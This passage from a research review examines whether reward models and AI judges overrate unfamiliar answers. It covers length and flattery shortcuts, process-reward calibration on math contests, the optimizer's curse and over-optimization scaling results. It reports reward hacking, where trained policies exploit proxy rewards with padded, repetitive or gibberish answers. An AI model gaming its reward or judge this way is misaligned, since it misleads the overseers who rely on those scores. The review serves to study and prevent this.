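Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two bodies of work by arguing that they apply to different settings. The outputs of networks with few inputs, no normalization and an unbounded output range continue in a straight line, while those of networks with many inputs tend to revert. Normalization can't be the whole explanation, because the features of unfamiliar inputs also shrank in the networks that Kang and colleagues trained without it. A reward model built from a language model has many inputs and plenty of normalization, so reversion is the better first guess for a typical unfamiliar response. However, its final component can still output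 scores well outside the training range.

### Following a shortcut

A reward model may also have learned to reward something that merely accompanied good answers in its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used training set. When only one of two answers was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, the strength of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's. An unfamiliar answer that contains far more of such a feature than any training example could get a very high score, much as speckled noise made the faces look older.

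Length is the best-known case. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 on pairs of answers. It agreed with people 81% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 48% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. The researchers also fitted a curve of score against length. The score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places dipped. The curve does not separate the effect of length from real differences in quality, but it gives no evidence that padding raises the score indefinitely.

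The shortcut can even run in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model lengthen correct solutions to school math problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one more often when the correct one was padded. Several newer models did so less often when it was padded, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when curating the training data to remove the preference for long answers. The older model would probably score an unusually long answer too high, and the newer ones would probably score it too low.

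### Telling the accounts apart

A study that tests only bad unfamiliar responses can't distinguish these accounts, because both reversion and a general tendency to score unfamiliar things too high would lead the reward model to overrate such responses. The test also needs good unfamiliar responses, at several levels of unfamiliarity, each in a plain version and a padded version with the same content.

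Suppose the good responses are worth 3 points more than the bad ones at every level of familiarity. Under reversion, the gap between their scores should shrink toward zero as the responses become less familiar. A general upward bias would raise both scores and leave the gap at 3. If the model extrapolates linearly, the scores should keep changing by about the same amount with each further step in the same direction, even past the highest or lowest score in the training data. A length shortcut would make the plain and padded versions score differently, and this should happen among familiar responses too.

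Researchers with access to the model's internals can also measure whether the features in its late layers shrink on unfamiliar inputs. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, the features shrank for blurred photographs but grew for noise that resembled wrinkles and for inputs designed to fool the network. Training and best-of-N sampling both favor responses with high scores, so the responses they select may be closer to those exceptions than to a blurred photograph.

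## Measuring the error on unfamiliar inputs before any optimization

Selecting high-scoring responses can make a reward model appear to overestimate rewards even if its average error is zero. To measure the average error without this selection effect, researchers have to sample unfamiliar inputs without regard to their scores, obtain a true value for each, and average the signed errors separately at each level of unfamiliarity. If reward models overestimate the value of unfamiliar outcomes, these averages should be positive and rise with unfamiliarity.

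Few published studies meet all of these conditions. Some report the size of the error but not its direction. Others find that reward models give higher scores to familiar text, but those studies don't measure what the text is worth.

### Why confidence has no direction

Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) reported an early test from the data-labeling company Scale AI in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a reward model that compares summaries and made its inputs less familiar by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. At a rate of 25%, this added the words "juryman", "vasty" and "trombidiid" to a sentence about whether a relationship could be fixed.

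The reward model's accuracy at picking the better summary fell as the damage increased, and it fell more when the summaries were damaged than when the prompt was. Its confidence (the probability it gave to the higher-scoring summary) at first fell more slowly than its accuracy, so it was overconfident about lightly damaged summaries. Under heavy damage, its confidence dropped sharply and matched its accuracy even better than on intact text.

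Overconfidence of this kind doesn't show whether the model overvalues or undervalues unfamiliar summaries. Suppose the model gives summary A a 90% chance of beating summary B, when people would prefer A only 75% of the time. It overestimates A's chance of winning by 15 points and underestimates B's by the same amount. If both summaries are equally damaged, these errors always cancel. Having people compare damaged summaries with intact ones would have revealed the direction of the error. The loss of confidence is at least consistent with the reversion toward a 50% win rate described earlier.

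### Success rates of partial solutions

Process reward models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare their scores with the success rates of partial solutions. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) did this in *Know What You Don't Know*, using six language models as solvers. Each solver wrote eight solutions to every problem. The researchers cut each solution off after every step, had the solver finish it eight times from that point, and counted the correct answers. With eight attempts, the estimated success rate of a single partial solution has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, but averaging over thousands of partial solutions cancels much of this noise.

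Park and colleagues plotted the signed errors of three process reward models on familiar and unfamiliar problems. The familiar problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The unfamiliar ones were the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder contest. The errors tended toward overestimation, more strongly on AIME.

They also report two numbers that help measure how much the model overestimates. To compute the first, the calibration error, they group predictions by score, take the absolute difference between the average score and the average success rate in each group, and average these differences. It equals the average signed error if the model overestimates in every group. The second is the part of the mean squared error that comes from overestimates. The table gives both for their main reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B,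 with the second as a share of the total mean squared error. The two R1 solvers are versions of Llama and Qwen trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Solver | MATH500: solved | Calibration error (points) | Share from overestimates | AIME: solved | Calibration error (points) | Share from overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 28 | 92% | 0.4% | 24 | 99% |
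| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 24 | 87% | 2.7% | 28 | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 16 | 85% | 9.3% | 40 | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 10 | 84% | 8.9% | 35 | 97% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 13 | 71% | 7.8% | 48 | 97% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 11 | 71% | 14% | 51 | 97% |

On AIME, overestimates account for nearly all of the squared error, so the average signed error is probably close to the calibration error, roughly +24 to +51 points. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) reused the published completions and found larger calibration errors for the same reward model on AIME, up to 77 points. The size of the error evidently depends on how it is measured, but both papers report overestimation.

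Park and colleagues also write that overestimation is worse for weaker solvers, which is true on MATH500, where the calibration error is almost three times as large for Llama-3.2-1B as for Qwen-2.5-7B. On AIME the pattern reverses, and the weakest solver has the smallest error. This is probably because every solver fails most AIME problems, so the error is close to the average score, and better solvers write failed attempts that look more convincing.

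### Unfamiliar or just difficult

This is the best evidence that the average error is upward, but the error may have little to do with unfamiliarity. Park and colleagues label AIME out-of-distribution without measuring how far it is from the training data. AIME problems are short questions in ordinary mathematical English, much like those in MATH500. They are harder, though, and difficulty alone can produce an overestimate, as described earlier.

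Another problem is that a probability can't be less than zero. A reward model can therefore underestimate a solver that succeeds 0.4% of the time by at most 0.4 percentage points on average, and almost any score it gives will be an overestimate. On MATH500, Qwen-2.5-7B succeeds about 80% of the time, so the average error could be from about −80 to +20 points. An overestimate of up to 10 points there, where the scale leaves more room to underestimate, is arguably better evidence of a tendency to overestimate than the 35-point overestimate on AIME, and it occurs on the familiar problems.

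That lean may arise partly because the solver can fail even after a valid step. A correct first step may deserve a high score for validity but only 0.1 as a forecast of whether a small language model will solve the problem. The reward model's input doesn't identify the solver that will finish the work, so the model can't adjust for a weak one.

The researchers' experiments on saving computation make it possible to separate the score from the success rate. They used the reward model's score p for a bare question, before any solution existed, to decide how many solutions to sample. The aim was a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, which requires

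N = log(1 − 0.99) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

One sample is enough only if p is at least 0.99. The Qwen reward model, as its developers released it, called for an average of 1.04 samples per question on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME. Since every question needs at least one, it must have given 0.99 or more to at least 96% of the MATH500 questions and 75% of the AIME questions. Meanwhile, the success rate of Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 80% on MATH500 to 9% on AIME. The overestimate grew because the solver failed more often, and not because the reward model scored unfamiliar questions higher. (A reward model trained to judge steps may have no meaningful score for a question with no steps, so these numbers describe an extreme case.)

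Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a judge's error on two sets of problems from the same source, one harder than the other. They work at FuturixAI, which built the judge. It estimates the probability that a finished answer is correct. While a small Qwen model trained on 5,584 problems from the MATH collection, the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the share of correct answers. In a second training run, on only the 1,758 problems that the small model had solved at most three times out of eight, the judge's average score was 0.28 and the true accuracy was 0.17, an overestimate of 11 points.

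The error changed sign on the hard problems, even though they were a subset of the original ones and their text was therefore no less familiar as a group. In both runs, the small model was learning from rewards based on the judge's scores, so its answers were not strictly free of optimization. But the gap in the first run stayed about the same for all 100 steps, which suggests that training did not cause it.

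Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the judge's errors to the share of wrong answers in each set. They had calibrated the judge on answers to math problems of mixed difficulty, 36% of which were correct. Suppose the judge gives an answer a score of 0.5 based on its features, and that score is right for the calibration set. Before the features are considered, the odds of a correct answer in that set are 0.36 / 0.64, or 0.56. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, so the features must multiply the odds by 1.78. In the hard set, where 17% of answers are correct, the same features raise the odds from 0.20 to only 0.36, so the answer has a 27% chance of being correct. In an easy set where 70% of answers are correct, the chance is 81%. A judge that gave both answers 0.5 would overestimate the one in the hard set by 23 points and underestimate the one in the easy set by 31. The measured errors are smaller,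 presumably because the judge detects some signs of difficulty.

When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen reward model on success rates for 500 other MATH problems, its calibration error on AIME with R1-Qwen-7B fell from 51 points to 7, although the training data included no AIME problems. If unfamiliarity alone inflated scores, more training on familiar problems should not have helped this much. Ma and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and learned a correction for its scores, which removed only about half of the calibration error on AIME. Difficulty may therefore not fully explain the error.

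### The missing control

Separating the two causes requires problems that are unfamiliar but easy. One way to get them is to translate easy problems, along with finished solutions to them, into a language that is rare in the reward model's training data. A finished solution is either right or wrong, so a careful translation doesn't change its true value.

Suppose 80% of the solutions are correct and the reward model gives the English versions an average score of 0.80. If unfamiliarity inflates scores, the translated versions should average more than 0.80. If scores revert to a constant of 0.50, the translated average should fall toward 0.50, for an error of up to −30 points. If only difficulty matters, the average should stay at 0.80. Yang's paired problems in two dialects would also work if the reward model outputs probabilities of success, because probabilities have no arbitrary offset.

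Researchers could also use the existing completions to compare partial solutions from MATH500 and AIME that have the same success rate. If they used the same eight attempts both to find partial solutions with low success and to measure the error, they would select some that had merely been unlucky, and these would look overrated. They could avoid this by using four attempts for the matching and the other four for the error.

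One result in Ma and colleagues' appendix comes close to the missing control. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model from 2023, predates the R1 solvers, so its training data probably included few solutions in their long, self-correcting style. The R1 solvers do well on MATH500, so their solutions there are unfamiliar in style but usually successful. If the paper defines the overestimated part of the error as Park and colleagues do, underestimates made up 63% of Math-Shepherd's squared error on MATH500 for R1-Llama-8B and 69% for R1-Qwen-7B. On AIME, with the same two solvers, overestimates made up 78%.

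The solutions were similar in style in both cases, but the success rates were very different, and the error seems to have varied with the success rates. A plausible explanation for the underestimates on MATH500 is that a solver that catches its own mistakes can recover from a step that would have made an earlier model fail. The Qwen reward model mostly overestimated the same solvers on both sets, so the style doesn't lower every reward model's scores.

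Some overestimates occur on easier material too. Agnihotri and Kapoor tried their judge on 1,024 answers in each of five domains. The code answers were correct 60% of the time, compared with 36% for math. Before calibration, the judge scored 487 of the code answers above 0.9, but only 74% of those were correct, so it overestimated this group by at least 16 percentage points. It scored 128 math answers above 0.9, and 87% of those were correct. The researchers suggest that a judge that reads code without running it misses the unusual case that makes a hidden test fail.

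These groups were chosen for their high scores, so their errors aren't the average for either domain. But the code group contains almost half of the answers, and difficulty can't explain why its error is larger than in math. The same paper reports a scalar reward model whose scores, put through the sigmoid, predicted 90% correct when the true rate was 47%. That gap isn't evidence of an upward bias, because training on comparisons leaves the scores free to shift by any constant.

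### Unusual words and styles

Studies of wording give more reason to expect underestimates. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words that are more frequent in English scored higher in all ten models when the question was about the best thing ever, in eight when it was about the greatest, and in seven when it was about the worst.

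The researchers compare this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them often. A simpler explanation is that positive words are more common in English and are also better answers to a question about the best thing ever. When the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the number of models that favored frequent words fell from ten to two for "best" and from eight to five for "greatest", but rose from seven to eight for "worst". That increase makes sense because negative words are better answers to the "worst" question but are less common, so sentiment had been hiding some of the effect of frequency.

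Some models therefore still score frequent words higher, but the effect depends heavily on the question. We can't tell whether this is an error, because nobody has established how good an answer each word is. If frequent words are no better than rare ones with the same sentiment, these models underrate the rare ones. But frequent words may be slightly better answers because more readers know them.

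Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with 1.8 million choices that 12,515 people had made between Wikipedia topics on a website. People ranked "Breathing" about 17th out of roughly 7,500 topics and "Electronics" 78th. On average, the reward models ranked them 321st and 3,966th. The models seem to underrate these two everyday things, which is the opposite of a bias toward the familiar. However, the models' rankings agreed only moderately with the human ranking, so topics near the top of the human ranking were bound to rank lower with the models on average. To learn whether familiarity matters, researchers would need to check across all the topics whether the difference between the human and model rankings varies with how common a topic is.

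Familiarity can also be a matter of style. Fein and colleagues measured how probable 4,800 answers to real users' prompts were under each of ten language models. To isolate each model's style, they subtracted the median for the other nine. An answer counts as typical of Qwen, for example, if a Qwen model assigns it a higher probability than the other models do. The correlations between this measure and the scores from five reward models averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model's scores had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with at least some language models' styles.

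The mixture of signs comes partly from the method. An answer that this measure rates as unusually probable under one model will be rated as relatively improbable under others, so a reward model that favors one style will tend to disfavor another. Subtracting the median also removes whatever makes an answer predictable to all ten models. The study is good evidence that reward models respond to style, but it can't show whether they give lower scores to unfamiliar text in general. Some of the favored styles may also come from models that write better answers.

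### Judges and predictable text

Language models that act as judges may also favor familiar answers. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) collected cases in which judges chose the wrong answer, and named one of the patterns "familiar knowledge bias". A judge with this bias prefers a response that repeats a well-known fact or idiom to one that follows the instruction more precisely. The cases show that judges make this mistake, but because the familiar answer is wrong in every one of them, they can't show whether judges favor unfamiliar answers by mistake just as often.

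Comparing judges with people gives stronger evidence. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, summarize a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that judges give higher scores than human raters do to text the judges can easily predict. If human ratings are taken as the true value, this is a signed error, and it implies that judges rate unpredictable text lower relative to predictable text than people would. If the human raters also favored familiar text, the judges' bias adds to theirs.

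Nik Khah and Bahreini themselves found very little of this. They tested whether the training that turns a language model into an assistant also makes it favor predictable writing. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through successive stages of training. At each stage, the model wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They measured predictability by the average surprise per token, where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gave to that token.

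After this training, the models wrote more predictable stories, with Zephyr's becoming about 24% less surprising to a model from the other family, but their judgments hardly changed. Before training, the OLMo-2 judge slightly preferred the more predictable of two stories. The preference was about 2 percentage points for an average pair, in which a typical token of one story was about 1.5 times as probable as in the other. Training added less than one point to any judge's preference for the more predictable story. This estimate is imprecise because there were only ten writing prompts, and an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most would be consistent with the data. If anything, Zephyr's final judge preferred the less predictable story.

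The researchers tried to produce stories of equal quality that differed only in predictability, which would have allowed a clean test. Asking Zephyr for improbable stories did not change how predictable they were. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a language model choose unlikely words more often, made the stories less predictable but also less coherent. One described a river as somehow missing from a map, even though the river had not existed for centuries. The researchers also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They then read eight pairs produced by higher-temperature sampling or by matching ordinary stories, without knowing which story was which, and judged the more predictable story better in six. A judge that made the same choices would match the human readers, so a preference for predictable text isn't always an error.

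Quality is easier to hold constant in tests of dialect, because researchers can put the same reply into two varieties of English. Mire and colleagues found a consistent preference for mainstream English when a program translated the replies, but this preference did not appear on pairs written by people.

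## Measuring the error after optimization

A reward model with an average error of zero can still overestimate the options people select with it, even if all of them are familiar. A gap between proxy reward and true value after training is therefore weak evidence that reward models overrate unfamiliar outcomes. Unfamiliarity can still widen the gap, however, and under some conditions more optimization makes the answers themselves worse.

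### The optimizer's curse

The effect got its name from *The Optimizer's Curse* by Smith and Winkler (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who always picks the highest should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

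Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't require the options to be equally good. It compares the analyst's pick with the truly best option. The pick has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher, so its overestimate must be at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and wasn't used to select it. The pick's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

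Clear differences between the options weaken the effect. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. Shared errors also weaken the effect. If an analyst overrates every option by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and selection adds no further overestimate. The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores for a prompt is harmless in best-of-N for the same reason.

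The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a simple reward model. Suppose the true values of the possible answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is the true value plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance s².

1. The scores have variance 1 + s², so the highest of N scores averages m√(1 + s²), where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.
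2. Noise contributes a share s²/(1 + s²) of the variance, and on average it contributes the same share of any particular score.
3. Multiplying the two gives the expected overestimate of the selected answer, m·s²/√(1 + s²).

For N = 100, m is about 2.51. If s = 0.5, the selected answer scores 2.81 on average and is worth 2.25, an overestimate of 0.56. If s = 2, it scores 5.61 and is worth 1.12, an overestimate of about 4.5. The average error across all 100 answers is zero in both cases.

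Even with the noisier reward model, the selected answer is better than a random one, which is worth 0 on average. Picking the highest score is the right choice here. Shrinking every score toward the average would correct the overestimate without changing which answer is selected.

### Why noisy scores win

The pick can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose 90 of the 100 answers are familiar, with s = 0.5, and 10 are unfamiliar, with s = 2. The two groups are equally good on average, but the unfamiliar scores have twice the spread. The top scorer is unfamiliar about 68% of the time. Unfamiliar winners score 4.1 on average but are worth 0.8, while familiar winners score 3.0 and are worth 2.4. This reward model has no upward bias on unfamiliar answers, but most of its top picks are unfamiliar, and it overrates those by more than 3 points on average.

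This result requires unfamiliar answers to have more variable scores than familiar ones. Kang and colleagues found that predictions revert to a constant guess, which would have the opposite effect. If every unfamiliar answer scored close to 0, one would almost never have the highest score among a hundred answers, and selection would favor familiar answers.

But reversion has exceptions, as described earlier. If even a few unfamiliar answers get very high scores, best-of-N will tend to pick them, though they might barely affect the average score of randomly chosen unfamiliar answers.

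### Over-optimization curves

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The effect is mild when the error in the score is independent, normally distributed noise. As selection gets stronger, the true value of the selected answer rises more slowly than its score, but it keeps rising.

In experiments at OpenAI, the true value eventually fell. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the starting policy's average score to zero for every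 reward model, so the proxy score minus the gold score measures how much the proxy overestimates or underestimates the change from that familiar starting point.

The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and declined. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold reward well:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

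The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold reward would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or N of about 1,400, and fall slightly to 1.16 by N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons improved the gold reward. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards after optimization. A KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the starting policy but not the gold reward, so it made the overestimate larger.

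Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline comes mainly from answers outside the proxy's training distribution. The proxy might score those answers using a shortcut such as length. This explanation is plausible. Their curves show that the error grows with optimization, but they didn't measure how far the answers were from the training data, so the curves don't show that unfamiliarity is the cause.

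The pattern also appears in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fit the win rates well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-N experiment with newer models and asked how much the amount of data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the average gain in true value over the starting policy cannot exceed

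σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, K, reflects how strongly the policy selects. For best-of-100, K is about 3.6 and the limit is 2.7σ, close to the 2.5σ that a perfect reward model would achieve. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and they provide no information about the rest. If p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 24%.

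The experiments are consistent with this account. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward, though one based on log M fit about as well. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward model is much like choosing among random normal draws with noisy information. This supports the noise model above as a description of the gold reward's rise to its peak, but not of its later decline.

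### A recent run with a rubric

Over-optimization also occurs when language models act as judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions. GPT-4o mini, a cheap judge, scored each answer against a rubric for its question. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the Qwen3 model's answers to 1,000 questions from a separate medical benchmark.

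At first, both scores rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 percentage points to 44. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Yang, Guo and colleagues don't treat the size of the gap between the two judges' scores as a measure of overestimation, because one judge may be more lenient. A constant difference in leniency can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. But the researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might also have changed as the policy changed.

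Late in the medical run, GPT-4o mini accepted about 40% of the criteria wrongly, according to the stronger judge, and the average gap between the scores was also about 40 points. If it had often rejected criteria that the stronger judge accepted, the gap should have been smaller. The errors therefore seem to have been almost all upward. (This is approximate, because the scores give some criteria more weight than others.)

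The researchers describe the benchmark as out-of-distribution because its questions come from a different source than the policy's training questions. The benchmark wasn't necessarily unfamiliar to GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model. The run is good evidence that optimization produced overestimates, but it doesn't show whether they were larger for answers unfamiliar to the judge.

### When optimization makes answers worse

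Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain a decline in true value, so at least one part of that description must be wrong. The size of the error may depend on how good the answer is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution and the average error is zero at every level of true value. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre answers, those worth between −1 and 1, and it scores all other answers exactly right.

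In this example, raising the minimum score for selection from 1 to 6 lowers the average true value of the selected answers from 0.74 to 0.41. About one answer in 800 scores above 6. Nearly all of these are mediocre answers whose scores contain a large upward error, since only about one answer in a billion is truly worth more than 6.

A reward model can also leave out something that matters. Gao and colleagues cite Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who showed in 2020 that optimizing a proxy that omits some attributes of value can, under certain conditions, cause an unlimited loss. Suppose a 100-word answer about a medicine is divided between instructions and warnings. Its true value is the square root of the number of instruction words plus the square root of the number of warning words, but the reward model counts only the instruction words. The answer with the highest reward has 100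 words of instructions and no warnings, and its true value is 10, compared with about 14 for an even split.

| Words of instructions | Words of warnings | Reward model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The true value rises and then falls, much as it does in the over-optimization curves, even though there is no noise. Relative to the first answer, the reward model overestimates the last answer by almost 9 points. If all the answers in the training data had similar warnings, the comparisons could not have taught the reward model that warnings matter.

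Heavy-tailed errors cause a different problem. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³ for any t above 1. A policy could write an ordinary answer 999 times out of 1,000 and an answer with an error above 1,000 once. This would raise the average proxy reward by about 1 or more, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013. With normally distributed scores that have a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.16.

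A policy like this gets a high proxy reward, but its answers are hardly better on average than they were before optimization. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", and prove that with heavy-tailed errors it can happen at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. A similar result holds when answers are selected for scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected answers falls back to that of a random answer as the threshold rises. If the errors are instead independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value indefinitely.

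Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 answers by a Llama chat model were approximately normal. In a separate search for high-scoring text, they found nothing extreme enough to give a policy a large reward at a small KL divergence. They measured the tail of the scores rather than of the errors, but heavy-tailed errors would usually make the scores heavy-tailed too. They therefore suspect that the declines in the OpenAI experiments came from errors that depend on the true value. They note that they couldn't search all possible text, and that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

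The most general result comes from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which proves that a reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still lead to a very bad policy if some kind of bad answer is rare enough in that data. The paper's example is a chatbot that gives harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. If such answers made up one in a million training examples, overrating each by 100 points would add only 0.0001 to the average error, but a policy that maximized the score might give only answers of this kind.

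Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for training with a penalty such as KL divergence, and show that in some settings no choice of training data prevents the problem. These worst-case results show that such a reward model is possible, not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri, Lang and colleagues expect deep learning to do better in practice.

The proof also doesn't imply that errors on rare answers tend to be overestimates. The same training data would allow a reward model that underrates the emoji answers by 100 points. A policy would then avoid those answers, and the error would do no harm. If the rare answers were excellent instead, the policy would miss them, and developers would probably never notice. Because optimization exposes overestimates but not underestimates, experience with trained policies can make reward models look more prone to overestimation than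 they are.

### Searching for overrated answers

The clearest examples of overrated answers come from researchers who looked for them. Bukharin and colleagues trained language models to write bad answers that a reward model would score highly. They targeted three reward models that ranked among the best on a standard benchmark. An attempt succeeded if the reward model preferred the new answer to an ordinary one and the judge preferred the ordinary one. The table shows the success rates according to human judges, who rated 50 samples for each method. It also includes the rates for policies that the researchers had simply trained for too long.

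| Reward model | Deliberate search | Ordinary over-optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

Some of the overrated answers were obviously bad. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, and another to long answers with gibberish in the middle.

The measured error depends on the judge. When a large Llama model replaced the human judges, the success rate against the 70-billion-parameter reward model fell from 83% to 24%. Bukharin and colleagues think the Llama judge may have overrated the bad answers too. An experiment that used this judge as its gold model would have missed most of the overestimates that people found.

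Ordinary over-optimization was much milder. In an experiment with a gold model, the researchers trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Only 1.34% of its answers to test prompts met the strict criterion described earlier (an above-average proxy score but a very low gold score). Under the looser criterion, the two models ranked the answers differently in 7.59% of cases. Many of the over-optimized answers were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. But the strict criterion doesn't count moderate overestimates, so the proxy may also have been inaccurate on answers outside the 1.34%.

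A deliberate search can show that badly overrated answers exist and that an optimizer can find them. It would find such answers even if the errors were symmetrical around zero, so it can't show that the average error is upward. If errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 32 answers in a million have an error above +4, and another 32 have an error below −4. A search for high-scoring bad answers will never return the second group.

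Researchers could put the same effort into the opposite search, for good answers with low scores. If it succeeded much less often, that would suggest that large overestimates are more common than large underestimates, or at least easier to find. But the comparison would cover only extreme errors, so the average error on unfamiliar answers could still be zero or negative.

### Comparing random and selected answers

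To separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of selection, researchers need to measure the signed error on random and selected answers that are equally unfamiliar. They could do this in four steps:

1. Choose a measure of unfamiliarity that doesn't use the reward model's score, such as how probable an answer's tokens are under the reward model's training data.
2. Collect answers selected with the reward model, either by best-of-N or by training a policy.
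3. Match each one with an answer to the same prompt that is equally unfamiliar and similar in length, but that nobody selected with this reward model. These could come from other language models, or from policies trained for other purposes.
4. Have people or a gold model judge both answers without seeing the scores, and measure both errors from the same familiar reference.

The next table shows what four simple accounts predict. It assumes that familiar and unfamiliar answers are equally good on average, that scores for familiar answers have noise of s = 0.5, and that each selected answer is the best of 100 from its own group.

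| How unfamiliarity affects scores | Random familiar | Random unfamiliar | Selected familiar | Selected unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| More noise (s = 2) | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Constant upward bias of 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| Half the response to true value, same noise | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |

Researchers who looked only at selected answers could easily mistake extra noise for an upward bias. Random unfamiliar answers distinguish the two, because their average error is zero with extra noise and +1 with an upward bias. In the last row, the scores revert halfway to the average, which happens to cancel the optimizer's curse exactly. With less noise, the reward model would underestimate even the unfamiliar answers it selected.

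A second reward model, trained on different comparisons and not used for selection, could help explain the errors on selected answers. Suppose the first model gives its selected answers an average score of 5.6, but their true average value is 1.1. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model should score these answers at about 1.1 on average. If it scores them at 3, about 1.9 points of the overestimate is shared, perhaps because both models reward length.

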